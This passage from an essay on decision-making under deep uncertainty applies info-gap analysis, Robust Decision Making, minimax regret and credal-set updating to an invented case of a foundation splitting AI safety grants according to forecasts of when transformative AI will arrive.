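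If the trustees can split the budget and returns are proportional to spending, an even split between A and B is worth 55 at either date, so no option is more robust for any requirement up to 55. Above 55 the even split fails, and giving everything to A is most robust. Raising the requirement from 55 to 56 therefore moves 50 million dollars from B to A.

Meeting a requirement on expected value does not guarantee the actual result. If the trustees fund A and arrival is late, they get 20 even if their estimate of 0.6 was sound. The even split guarantees a minimum for the actual result as well as for the expected value.

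### Opportuneness

An estimate can also be wrong in a helpful direction. Opportuneness is the smallest error that would make some much better result, $w$, possible:

$$\hat{\beta}_c(w) = \min\left\{h \ge 0 : \max_{|p-0.6| \le h} V_c(p) \ge w\right\}.$$

A smaller number is better here because a smaller surprise would be enough to reach $w$. The formula gives $(w-68)/80$ for A and $(w-42)/80$ for B. The estimate would have to be wrong by 0.15 for A and 0.475 for B to make an expected value of 80 possible. C and the even split can never reach 80.

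Ben-Haim expects people concerned with safety to look at robustness first and to use opportuneness mainly for breaking ties. The foundation faces such a tie when it requires a value of at least 50. Any split that gives A between 44% and 57% and B the rest meets that requirement at both dates, so it tolerates any error in the forecast. Opportuneness favors giving A 57% over 44%, because the 57% split would reach an expected value of 60 if the probability of early arrival were 0.875, which is 0.275 above the forecast, while the 44% split could not reach 60 at any probability.

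He adds that giving up a little robustness can sometimes add a lot of opportuneness. If A's share rises to 60%, the split falls below 50 only when the probability is under 0.125, and the error needed to reach 60 drops from 0.275 to 0.15. Many trustees would accept that exchange, but opportuneness describes the best case within a range without measuring how likely that case is.

### The estimate still matters

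With a requirement of 50 and an estimate of 0.6, A tolerates an error of 0.225 and B fails. If the estimate is 0.3, B is worth 66 and tolerates an error of 0.2, while A is worth 44 and fails. Because the trustees could not choose between these two forecasts, they still can't choose between A and B.

A is worth at least 50 whenever the probability is 0.375 or more, and B whenever it is 0.5 or less. A's robustness is the distance from the estimate down to 0.375, and B's is the distance up to 0.5. Moving the estimate therefore makes one option more robust and the other less robust by the same amount.

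If A and B are the only options, info-gap analysis gives the same answer as expected value at the best estimate, provided the requirement is above 20 and at least one of them meets it. Both lose 0.8 units for each percentage point of error in the harmful direction, so the option with the higher expected value at the best estimate can also tolerate a larger error before it falls below the requirement. Info-gap analysis can change the decision only when the options differ in how sensitive they are to the forecast, as A does from C and from the even split.

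In his answers to frequently asked questions, Ben-Haim (2010) concedes that changing the best guess usually changes the decision. He replies that using an estimate does not mean believing it, since the purpose of the analysis is to find out how wrong it can be. The analysis does this for each option separately. But the trustees can't decide which estimate to start from just by knowing that A survives an error of 0.225 from one estimate and B survives an error of 0.2 from another.

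### When the shape of the forecast is wrong

Errors can also affect the shape of a whole timeline forecast, and Technion's summary gives the tail of a probability distribution as an example of an info-gap. Suppose the trustees start from this invented forecast:

| Arrival | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 10% |

With the straight-line payoffs used earlier, the average wait from 2030 is 16 years, so A is again worth 68. Now suppose the forecast's right tail is too thin. The true distribution gives a weight of $1-k$ to the forecast and a weight of $k$ to arrival in 2070 or later, when A is worth 20. A's expected value is then

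$$68(1-k) + 20k = 68 - 48k,$$

and its robustness is $(68-r)/48$. At a requirement of 60, A tolerates a $k$ of about 17%, and at 50 it tolerates 37.5%. C gains slightly from a fatter tail, because it is worth more if arrival is late. It can tolerate any error of this kind as long as the requirement is no higher than 47.

The result depends on which parts of the forecast the trustees trust. If they trust the probabilities for 2030 and 2040, only the 40 percentage points on 2050 and 2060 can move to a later date. Moving all 40 raises the average wait to 22.5 years and lowers A to 55, the lowest this kind of error alone can take it. If the requirement is 60, A still meets it when up to about 25 of those points move.

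In this second case, the chance of arrival by 2040 stays at 50% however fat the tail becomes. A funder who checked only the median would miss an error that could reduce A's value by 13 units. The loss could be larger if a safety grant made now would be worth less than 20 when AI arrives in, say, 2100.

### Is info-gap a form of maximin?

Ben-Haim's 2006 book presented info-gap as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has disputed this since 2006. His paper *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) proves that the method is an instance of Abraham Wald's maximin rule.

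The proof treats the analysis as a game. A trustee names an option and a size of error, and an opponent then picks any probability within that error. If the option still meets the requirement, the trustee's score is the size of the error. Otherwise the score is zero. Suppose the requirement is 60 and the trustee names A with an error of 0.1. The lowest probability the opponent can pick is 0.5, where A is worth 60, so the trustee scores 0.1. If the trustee names an error of 0.11, the opponent can pick 0.49, where A is worth 59.2, and the trustee scores zero. Maximin chooses the option and error size with the highest guaranteed score, and that option is the most robust.

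In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) adds that the robustness measure is a reinvention of the "radius of stability". Engineers and mathematicians have used that term since about 1960 for how far they can disturb a system in any direction before it becomes unstable.

Ben-Haim answers that the two rules can't be identical, because they sometimes choose differently. In the foundation's table, for example, if the trustees believe that their estimate of 0.6 is wrong by at most 0.3, A's lowest expected value is 44 and C's is 45.5, so maximin picks C. If they require an expected value of at least 50, info-gap analysis picks A, although A might fall short, because C can't reach 50 even when the estimate is right.

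Both claims are correct, because Sniedovich's theorem applies maximin to sizes of error and Ben-Haim's reply applies it to payoffs. Ben-Haim also accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as maximin by assuming a suitable range of error, which for this choice of A would be 0.225. The theorem refutes the claim that the method is radically new, but it gives the trustees no reason to prefer C. Wintle and colleagues, quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), more usefully describe info-gap analysis as finding the worst case at one size of error after another, which shows how an option's guarantee declines as the error grows.

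### Is the analysis only local?

Sniedovich's other objection matters more to a funder. The calculation works outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so it ignores how an option performs beyond that point. Under deep uncertainty the estimate may be a wild guess and there are no grounds for thinking the truth lies near it, so he argues that the chooser should examine the whole range of possibilities.

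With the foundation's estimate of 0.6 and a requirement of 46, A tolerates an error of 0.275 and C only 0.2, so the method prefers A. But A meets the requirement only at probabilities of 0.325 or more, 67.5% of the range from 0 to 1, while C meets it at 0.8 or less, 80% of the range. If the estimate were 0.55, the method would prefer C. Counting shares of the range isn't neutral either, since it gives a probability of 0.01 as much weight as one of 0.5.

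Ben-Haim replies that the ranges keep growing, so the analysis extends as far from the estimate as an option's robustness allows. The more robust an option is, the farther from the estimate it deserves confidence. He also argues that a worst-case analysis needs a meaningful worst case, and that people who barely understand a process can't say what the limits of possibility are.

This defence is weak when the only unknown is a single probability, because the trustees can check every value from 0 to 1. It is stronger for payoffs, which have no natural limit. But even with payoffs, two options have the same robustness if they first fail at the same distance from the estimate, even if only one recovers beyond that point.

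Another of Ben-Haim's arguments for relying on robustness is that the more robust option is often also more likely to succeed. In his simplest example, one option has a known result, like the even split, and the other doesn't, like A. We can tell without a forecast that the even split will meet any requirement up to 55 and miss any higher one, so A can't be a worse bet when the requirement is above 55.

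Outside such cases, the argument depends on conditions that may not hold. At a requirement of 46, A fails if the true probability is below 0.325, and C fails if it is above 0.8. A is the better bet only if a probability below 0.325 is less likely than one above 0.8, and robustness alone can't establish that. Ben-Haim also cites evidence of robust strategies among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competition eliminates those who bet badly. A foundation dividing its budget around the arrival of transformative AI can't bet repeatedly in this way.

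The ecologist Mark Burgman defended a more modest use of the method. He argued that once people have chosen a plan, they want to know how wrong their estimate can be before the plan fails. Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, replied that ecologists actually use info-gap to choose their plans. He may be right, but Burgman's version would still help the foundation. Trustees who had already chosen A by expected value would learn that it stays above 50 unless the probability of early arrival is below 0.375. They could then ask their forecasters about that figure.

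### What Hayes and colleagues found

In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed how ecologists had applied the method. They advised against using it as a default and raised four concerns: its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its local nature, arbitrary choices about how errors grow, and ad hoc appeals to plausibility.

The foundation's choice can depend on how far the range extends in each direction, and info-gap theory has no formula for setting this. So far the ranges have extended equally far both ways. Suppose the trustees think forecasters are more likely to overstate the probability of early arrival than to understate it, and let the range extend twice as far down as up, from $0.6-2h$ to $0.6+h$. At a requirement of 46, A's robustness halves to 0.1375 while C's stays at 0.2, so C becomes the more robust option.

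Judging whether an option is robust enough is just as difficult. Ben-Haim calls this a value judgement, but it also depends on how large forecast errors usually are. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2047. On the example curve, that shift raises the probability of arrival before 2040 from 15% to 31%, a change of 0.16. An error of that size in the other direction would reduce A's value from 68 to 55.2. If the requirement is 60, A can tolerate an error of only 0.1, which is small by this standard.

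In a passage that Sniedovich quotes, Hayes and colleagues object that such appeals to plausibility are incompatible with the theory's core premise that nobody knows how large the error might be. They are right about the inconsistency. The comparison with past revisions is still sensible, but trustees who make it are again deciding which probabilities to take seriously, as they would with a credal set.

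The review also found that ecologists almost always analysed errors in their models' parameters but typically ignored errors in the models' structure and dependence between the parameters. The foundation would make a similar mistake if it relied on the even split's immunity to errors in the probability without questioning the payoffs. The split has that immunity because its payoff in the table is 55 at both dates. If the true payoffs of A and B are both 10% lower than in the table, the split is worth only 49.5 and misses a requirement of 50.

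Errors in several quantities also add up. A still meets a requirement of 60 if the forecast probability is 0.1 too high or the forecast payoffs are about 12% too high, but not if both are. If the true probability is 0.55, the forecast payoffs can be only about 6% too high before A falls short.

### Who sets the requirement

Many of Ben-Haim's examples include a requirement. A regulator may demand that a device fail less than once in a million years, or a fiduciary rule may require an investment to break even. He also suggests that people who talk of maximising often have a requirement in mind. A firm's owner may say she wants it to last as long as possible, but be satisfied with another forty years.

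Philanthropy rarely has a sharp line between success and failure. A company that misses its break-even point may close, whereas a foundation that achieves 49 instead of 50 has done slightly less good. Helgeson describes setting a performance threshold as declaring that what matters most is whether a policy does at least that well. The analysis then no longer distinguishes between results on the same side of the threshold. With a requirement of 50, expected values of 20 and 49 both count as failure, and 51 and 68 both count as success. Few trustees would care about the difference between 49 and 51 but ignore the larger one between 51 and 68.

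Whoever sets the requirement can also influence the choice. A director who wants to fund A needs only to persuade the board that anything below 56 is unacceptable, since the even split then fails. A director who prefers diversification can propose 55 instead, and neither has to mention AI timelines. The trustees would be wise to agree on a requirement, and on the reasons for it, before anyone calculates how robust the options are.

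A legal duty or a promise to a partner can set a real minimum, though usually for a particular programme and not for the whole budget. Matching other funders is a poor reason for one. Ben-Haim observes that a stockbroker's real requirement is to beat other brokers, because that attracts clients. But the families a vaccination campaign reaches gain nothing from a foundation's rank among funders. They would bear much of the harm from a shortfall, and they seldom have a say in where the minimum is set.

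The most defensible basis for the requirement is what the money could achieve without relying on the forecast. For the foundation this is 55, from the even split, so a riskier allocation should have an expected value above 55 to be worth considering, and A's is 68. But a requirement of 55 would make the even split the most robust choice, because it always meets that requirement, while A could fall short. A funder using this requirement would never take a risk for a higher expected value, however favourable the forecast.

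The trustees can compare the whole robustness curves instead of fixing a requirement. Sniedovich notes that info-gap analysts generally treat the requirement as adjustable and look at how much robustness each level allows. The trustees would then see that moving from A to the even split lowers expected value by 13 units at their best estimate and removes all dependence on the probability of early arrival. The curves also show that A is worth less than 55 if that probability is below 0.4375, but the trustees still have to judge how seriously to take that possibility when deciding whether the move is worthwhile.

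## Robust Decision Making: testing allocations against many futures

Trustees who can't agree on a best estimate can't start an info-gap analysis, but they can use Robust Decision Making (RDM), which starts from a plan. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis backward. Planners usually agree on a prediction first and then choose the plan that suits it. With RDM, they ask what they would have to believe about the future to reject a plan in favour of another.

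### From a plan to its weak points

In an RDM analysis, the people responsible for a decision first agree on their goals, their options and the uncertainties that matter. Analysts then run each option through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They search the results for the conditions that separate an option's failures from its successes, a step called scenario discovery. The participants decide which remedies for the failures are worth their drawbacks, and the cycle starts again with the improved options.

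RAND followed these steps for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency had written a long-range plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated cases that differed in climate, the price of imported water and the agency's success in recycling water, among other things. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 cases.

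Scenario discovery showed that the failures were explained by three of the six uncertain factors acting together. Rainfall had to fall by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers had to fall by at least 3%, and climate change had to reduce imports more than expected. Allowing the agency to revise the plan as conditions changed cut the failures to about 30. The agency also decided to expand recycling and store more water from wet years, which cut them to 25. Adopting every measure RAND considered would have removed almost all the failures, but would have been harder to carry out.

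The foundation can follow the same steps. Its futures are the arrival years from 2030 to 2070, its model is the set of straight-line payoffs used earlier, and its options are A, B, C and the minimax-regret split, which gives 56% to A and 44% to B. Suppose the trustees accept a regret of at most 30. An allocation then passes in a given year if its payoff is within 30 units of the best option's payoff for that year.

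With $t$ as the number of years from 2030 to arrival, A's regret is zero until B overtakes it in 2052 and $4t - 90$ after that. It reaches 30 when $t$ is 30, so A fails if AI arrives after 2060. The other results follow in the same way.

| Allocation | Fails if AI arrives | Share of years passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | After 2060 | 75% |
| B | Before 2045 | 62.5% |
| C | Before late 2041 or after late 2064 | 57% |
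| 56% A, 44% B | Before about 2035 or after about 2066 | 76% |

The split passes in barely more years than A does, although its worst regret is 39 and A's is 70. It fails at both ends of the range, which suggests changing the shares. Raising A's share to two thirds lowers the regret in 2030 to exactly 30, which eliminates the early failures. The new split fails only after late 2063 and passes in 84% of years, more than any other division between A and B, but the regret if AI arrives in 2070 rises from 39 to 47.

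### Scenario discovery with several unknowns

When the arrival date is the only unknown, the trustees can find the failures by hand. Real applications have many more unknowns. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, describe an early application by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for cleaner technology. There were too many possible combinations of assumptions to test, so they used a search algorithm to select 1,611 representative ones. They then identified the five factors that mattered most and compared the policies as those five varied. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and if new technologies either became cheaper with use or were ones people learned from by adopting. RDM analysts finish by checking whether varying the factors they had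 set aside produces counterexamples to their conclusion.

Adding a second unknown to the foundation's example shows what the search involves. Ord's critics argued that urgent safety work stays useful if AI arrives late, so suppose that A's payoff in 2070 could be anything from 20 to 60. If it is $a$, A's regret after B overtakes it is

$$t\left(4.5 - \frac{a}{40}\right) - 90.$$

A now fails only if arrival comes after 2060 and $a$ is below 60. As with the water plan, neither condition is enough alone. But this description is too broad, because A still passes in almost half of the futures that meet both conditions. A narrower one, arrival after about 2064 and a late payoff below 40, covers only failures but misses about half of them. Scenario discovery algorithms routinely make this tradeoff, since an exact description of the failures is often too complicated to use. The broad version is probably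 good enough for the foundation, because the trustees can see from it that if they're worried about A, they should find out which safety projects would still be worth something in the 2060s.

The search can also show which disagreements are irrelevant. In 2007 the United States Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know if it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to cover. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would cover none of these losses, and concluded that the guarantee would be expensive. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about Congress reversed this result, and Congress renewed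 the guarantee.

### Counting years equally is a forecast

Readers can easily take "A passes in 75% of the years" to mean "A has a 75% chance of passing". The two are the same only if AI is equally likely to arrive in every year from 2030 to 2070, which none of the forecasters quoted earlier believes. An analyst who ranks plans by the share of futures they pass is treating those years as equally likely without saying so.

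There is also no single neutral way to count futures. The second column below measures the wait from the start of 2027 and gives equal weight to equal proportional increases, so going from 5 years to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The third column uses the invented forecast from the info-gap example.

| Allocation | Each year counts equally | Each proportional increase counts equally | Invented forecast |
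|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 62.5% | 33% | 50% |
| C | 57% | 35% | 40% |
| 56% A, 44% B | 76% | 58% | 65% |
| 67% A, 33% B | 84% | 94% | 90% |

The 56/44 split is slightly ahead of A in the first column and far behind it in the other two. A simulation with dozens of unknowns has the same problem for each one, because someone must choose its range and spacing. Likewise, the 120 failures out of 200 in the water study amount to a 60% chance of failure only if the sampled cases match the true probabilities.

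In a 1972 paper cited by Mogensen and Thorstad, the operations researchers Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta measured a decision's robustness by the share of acceptable outcomes it leaves open. They observed that this amounts to treating all outcomes as equally likely and valuing each acceptable one at 1 and each unacceptable one at 0.

But the trustees can skip the counting and compare the failing years directly, since those don't depend on any weights. The 67/33 split passes in every year that A does, and in nearly four more. Compared with the 56/44 split, it gains the years before about 2035 and loses roughly two years in the mid-2060s, so a trustee only needs to judge which of those periods is more likely to contain the arrival. Ord, whose forecast is far from the earliest, puts about 20% on arrival by 2031. Trustees who disagree about almost everything else could agree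 on this comparison, which seems to be the best argument for RDM in the foundation's case.

### Why measures of robustness disagree

"Robust" has no single meaning in this literature. The table applies four common measures to the foundation's options, with every year counted equally.

| Allocation | Share of years passed | Worst regret | Average payoff | Gap between best and worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
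| A | 75% | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 62.5% | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 57% | 55 | 47.5 | 5 |
| Even split of A and B | 75% | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| 56% A, 44% B | 76% | 39.4 | 55.6 | 10 |
| 67% A, 33% B | 84% | 46.7 | 56.7 | 26.7 |

A different allocation is best on each measure. The 67/33 split passes in the most years, the 56/44 split has the smallest maximum regret, A has the highest average, and the even split has no spread.

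*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) sets out a common framework for calculating such measures and predicting when they will agree, and tests it on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. Much of the disagreement in the foundation's table comes from choices made before any averaging. One choice is whether to record a result as a payoff, a regret or a pass or fail. Regrets of 31 and 70 each count as one failure in the first column, but they are very different in the second. Another choice is which futures to include. Worst regret depends on a single future for each option, here always 2030 or 2070, while the share passed and the average use all of them.

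*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds the same dependence on a few futures across many examples, whether the planner has a short list of options or a continuous range. It also warns that firms competing for public money could propose projects designed to change their rivals' regrets. It suggests measuring regret against the median option instead of the best, which would make such manipulation harder. In the foundation's original table, C is the median option at both dates, so it would have no regret and the rule would select it.

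A decision rule can rank last by one measure and first by another. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) considers a planner who must estimate probabilities from 55 observations before deciding. The simplest planner treats the estimates as exact, while more cautious ones allow for error. The study simulated 100 samples at each point on a grid of possible true probabilities. The simplest planner ranked last by worst payoff, second by worst regret, behind one who allowed for a small error, and first by average payoff with all the probabilities weighted equally. An analyst could therefore use the same simulations to argue for or against caution by choosing the measure.

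Rennels and colleagues note that measures based on regret tend to rank policies alike, and that pass-or-fail measures are more likely to change the order. In the foundation's example, however, two regret measures disagree. A has the lowest average regret in the table, about 15, but its worst-case regret is the second highest. Average and worst-case regret agree when the policies that avoid large mistakes also do well in ordinary cases, whereas A does well in most years by accepting a large mistake in a few.

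The choice of limit matters as much as the choice of measure. With a limit of 20 instead of 30, A passes in 69% of years, more than any other option in the table. With a limit of 40, the 56/44 split passes in every year. The trustees have no obvious reason to prefer 30, and they had the same difficulty setting the requirement in info-gap analysis.

Some analysts respond by reporting several measures. *How robust is a robust policy?* compared policies for making the European energy system more sustainable under five measures, and found it especially useful to keep the average result separate from the spread around it. On the foundation's figures, moving from A to the even split lowers the average payoff by 5 units and removes a gap of 80. Separate measures show this trade-off, which a single score would hide, but the foundation would still have to decide whether to accept it.

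### RDM and info-gap analysis on the same problem

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied RDM and info-gap analysis to the same choice between greenhouse gas emissions paths. In the example, the climate might cross a threshold beyond which it responds abruptly, and policymakers might learn about the threshold over time. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues attributed the differences to the order in which each method does its analysis, how it treats gains and losses, and how it uses imprecise information about probabilities.

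On the foundation's figures, the order of analysis alone is enough to make the two methods disagree. Suppose the trustees' best estimate is arrival in 2050 and they again accept a regret of 30. The 56/44 split tolerates an error of about 14.6 years before it fails, the 67/33 split 13.75 years, and A only 10. Info-gap analysis therefore ranks the 56/44 split first, while counting years ranks the 67/33 split first. If the best estimate is 2038 instead, the 67/33 split tolerates an error of almost 26 years and the 56/44 split less than 3, because the early arrival years in which the 56/44 split fails are close to 2038. Counting years gives the same answer for both estimates because it doesn't use a best estimate, but its answer depends on the range of years considered, so the trustees have to defend either an estimate or a range.

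Sniedovich, the critic of info-gap theory, attacked a draft of the comparison. According to his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, the draft examined four strategies and 2,662 possible values of the uncertain quantities, few enough for a computer to check every one. He rightly held that the whole range could be analysed, and he saw no reason to work outwards from an estimate instead. The draft also stated that neither method strictly ranks the options. Sniedovich called this a distortion, since Ben-Haim's books tell readers to choose the most robust option for a given requirement. Both descriptions are partly right, because info-gap ranks the options once a requirement is set, but the analyst may leave the choice of requirement to others.

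*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) suggests comparing such methods step by step, starting with how each generates alternatives and samples futures. This is more useful to the foundation than asking which method is more robust, because the foundation's biggest improvement came from proposing a new split, which either method could then have tested.

### Robust satisficing

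RDM's developers often say that it clarifies trade-offs and leaves the choice to others. They also recommend a decision rule, robust satisficing, which means choosing a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures instead of looking for the best one.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether this rule is defensible, starting with what kind of evidence could support it. Lempert and his co-workers have written that experience must show whether RDM improves decisions, but the methods are too young to have a record on policies whose effects take decades. RAND's own examples show that a water agency and Congress acted in line with the analysis, but not that either ended up better off as a result. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the rule has to be judged on its theoretical merits.

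Robust satisficing is attractive mainly because a plan chosen on a best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence leaves open. The usual rules for credal sets have a related weakness, because each gives too much weight to one or two distributions. Robust satisficing would take all of them into account. Suppose the trustees put the probability of early arrival between 0.2 and 0.7 and require an expected value of at least 50. A meets the requirement over 65% of that range, B over 60%, and an even split over all of it.

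The figure "65% of the range" depends on how the range is measured. Claiming that A is acceptable under more distributions than B requires such a measure, and the obvious one weights every value between 0.2 and 0.7 equally. If those weights are probabilities, the average probability of early arrival is 0.45, and a trustee who accepts that might as well maximise expected value and fund A. The case for the rule would then depend on the kind of probability that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

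Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. On some accounts of imprecise probability, the whole credal set is the right response to vague evidence, and its members are not rival candidates for the truth, so the share of members under which a plan is acceptable is not the probability of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they note that RDM's developers often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply doesn't apply to arrival years, because exactly one year will turn out to be the true one. Weighting the years equally therefore looks very much like assigning them probabilities.

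They also question why a planner should settle for "good enough". In the economist Herbert Simon's work, satisficing saves effort because a person stops searching at the first acceptable option. RDM analysts do look for new options, but they apply the rule to plans already in front of them, where choosing a better one takes no extra effort. Suppose the foundation requires a payoff of at least 45. C and an even split of A and B both meet this requirement in every year, so the rule permits either, even though the even split always does more good. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a test that an acceptable plan must pass, and using other principles, such as dominance, to choose among the plans that pass it.

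Voting theory may offer a better reason to count acceptable results. Martin Starr proposed a rule in the 1960s that, applied here, counts each arrival year as one vote for the option that does best in that year, as in an ordinary election. Under this rule, A beats B by 56% to 44%. If someone divides A into two slightly different safety programmes, one a little better before 2041 and the other a little better after, each gets about 28% and B wins, although B has not changed. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where each voter supports every acceptable candidate, so the two safety programmes would not take votes from each other.

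This advantage disappears if the pass mark depends on regret, as it usually does in RDM. One version of the endowment D does 200 units of harm if AI arrives in 2030 and is worth 150 in 2070, with a straight line between. D passes in only a third of the years, but including it raises the best achievable result after 2061, which increases the regret of every other option. The 56/44 split then passes in 67% of years instead of 76%, while A still passes in 75%, so including D moves A ahead of the split.

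Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. If the trustees require a payoff of 50, A meets it in 62.5% of years and the 56/44 split meets it in every year, with or without D. They add that a measure based on regret doesn't reflect how bad a catastrophe is when nobody could have prevented it. RDM's developers have defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives. That argument is weak if it is about reputation. A stronger one is that in futures where every option misses a fixed threshold, the threshold gives no guidance, but a funder would still want to know which option loses least.

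The analogy with voting doesn't show that approval voting is the best system. Other voting methods need no threshold, and Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest obstacle to combining robustness with satisficing. If options were compared in pairs, for example, allocation A would win every comparison, because it does better than each other allocation in the table in more than half of the years. It would win despite its regret of 70 if AI arrives in 2070. A funder who dislikes that result cares about the size of the losses as well as how often they occur.

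### Proposals for AI policy

No full RDM study of AI timelines or AI safety funding appears to have been published. RAND's nearest work has the same aim but does not follow the RDM procedure. Lempert argued in general terms in 2025 for using these methods in a period of social transformation, with several competing models and with the people affected taking part. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take a similar view of national security. They argue that the United States should avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy relies on making the AI industry more resilient and countering rivals' AI-enabled forces. It draws on how the Cold War nuclear rivalry became more stable, so its strength depends on how closely AI resembles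 nuclear weapons.

A simulation would be feasible to build because free software for exploratory modelling already exists. A model of AI governance could vary the arrival date together with events such as a blockade of Taiwan, a change of government in Washington or the loss of chip factories, and show in which futures a think tank's plan fails. The foundation could use such a model to test its late payoff for A. But the model would need payoffs for thousands of futures, and the trustees had trouble justifying six. If many funders relied on the same model, they would also share its flaws, whereas separate teams might make different mistakes.

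The idea of a policy that works on any timeline is already common in AI policy, though without the simulations used in Robust Decision Making. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that many safety advocates, his company included, have so far focused on measures that keep options open or allow a fast reaction later. *What if the timelines are correct?* (Clark, 2025) lists some that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had advocated: independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip manufacturing and electricity, and better security at the leading AI developers. He called these "no regret" actions because they would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

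He then asked whether they would be enough if it arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and answered "almost certainly not!" Very short timelines might call for measures that he would regret if the forecast was wrong. Extreme security could make a laboratory's staff miserable and slow their work until the laboratory abandoned the measures. Mandatory testing before release would add friction and could provoke a political backlash, and he saw the fight over California's SB 1047 as a preview. Dramatic warnings about a particular misuse could discredit the people who gave them if nothing happened, or give someone the idea.

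Clark uses "no regret" to mean useful at every date, which is much weaker than having no regret in the technical sense. C, for example, is worth between 45 and 50 whenever AI arrives, so the foundation would never have wasted its money, but C's regret is 55 if AI arrives in 2030. Clark has the same kind of doubt about very short timelines, when modest measures could all succeed and still achieve far less than stronger ones would have.

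Some items on the list may not be useful at every date either. More chips and electricity could bring powerful AI sooner, which would make the arrival date depend partly on the policy. People also disagree about what counts as a drawback. Clark treats slower technical progress as a reason for regret, while someone who thinks powerful AI is very dangerous would count it in favour of mandatory testing, even if such AI turned out to be decades away.

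## Revising the allocation as years pass without arrival

The trustees don't have to spend all 100 million dollars at once. If they spread their grants over time, they can learn something about when transformative AI will arrive as each year passes without it, and redirect the money they have left.

### How the probability falls

Suppose that at the start of 2027 the trustees give early arrival a probability of 0.6, spread evenly over the next ten years, and late arrival 0.4. (This stretches "early" to cover every year up to 2036.) Each of those ten years then has a 6% chance. After $n$ years without arrival, the trustees drop the years that have passed and rescale the rest:

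$$p_n = \frac{0.6 - 0.06n}{1 - 0.06n}.$$

After five years this is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, just below the threshold of 0.4375 at which A and B have equal expected value. With constant returns, the trustees would fund A every year through 2031 and B from 2032. Anyone who held the forecast in 2027 could have worked out when the switch would come, so it would not be a change of mind.

Other rules respond at different speeds. The table shows A's share of the money granted after a given number of years. The rest goes to B, and the payoffs are unchanged. For the credal set, the trustees take each probability between 0.2 and 0.7, spread it over the ten years in the same way, and update it separately.

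| Years without arrival | $p_n$ | Expected value, constant returns | Expected value, square-root returns | Credal set, minimax regret | Credal set, worst-case expected value | Minimax regret without probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 72% | 52.5% | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 100% | 61% | 39% | 50% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0% | 49% | 24% | 50% | 56% |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
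| 10 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Minimax regret without probabilities doesn't change the allocation until early arrival is impossible. After nine years the probability of early arrival is only 0.13, but the rule still gives A more than half the money.

How fast expected value responds depends on the trustees' initial confidence. They would have kept funding A into the tenth year if they had started at 0.9, but switched within six months if they had started at 0.45. The response also depends on how the forecast spreads probability across the years. If all of the 0.6 fell between 2032 and 2036, five years without arrival would give them no reason to revise their estimate.

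The fixed payoffs probably overstate the value of A. A safety grant made in 2035 has little time to help if AI arrives in 2036, whereas a thirty-year programme that starts in 2032 can still finish before 2070. Accounting for this would make the switch to B happen earlier.

Updating each forecast separately also ignores some of the evidence. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The flips are independent under each candidate probability, so updating the candidates one by one leaves the range unchanged even after 100 flips, although the flips should have made some candidates much less plausible than others.

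*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) fixes this by giving each forecast a weight, which falls if the forecast gave the observed events a lower probability than another forecast did. Suppose the trustees have two forecasts, 0.2 and 0.7. The first gave five years without arrival a 90% chance and the second gave it 65%, so the weight on 0.7 falls to 65/90, or 0.72, while the weight on 0.2 stays at 1. The method measures regret against the best option for each arrival date, then averages it under each forecast. On that measure, A's share would stay at 56% without the weights and fall to 39% with them. As evidence accumulates in favour of one forecast, the rule approaches maximising expected value under that forecast.

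### How much to spend each year

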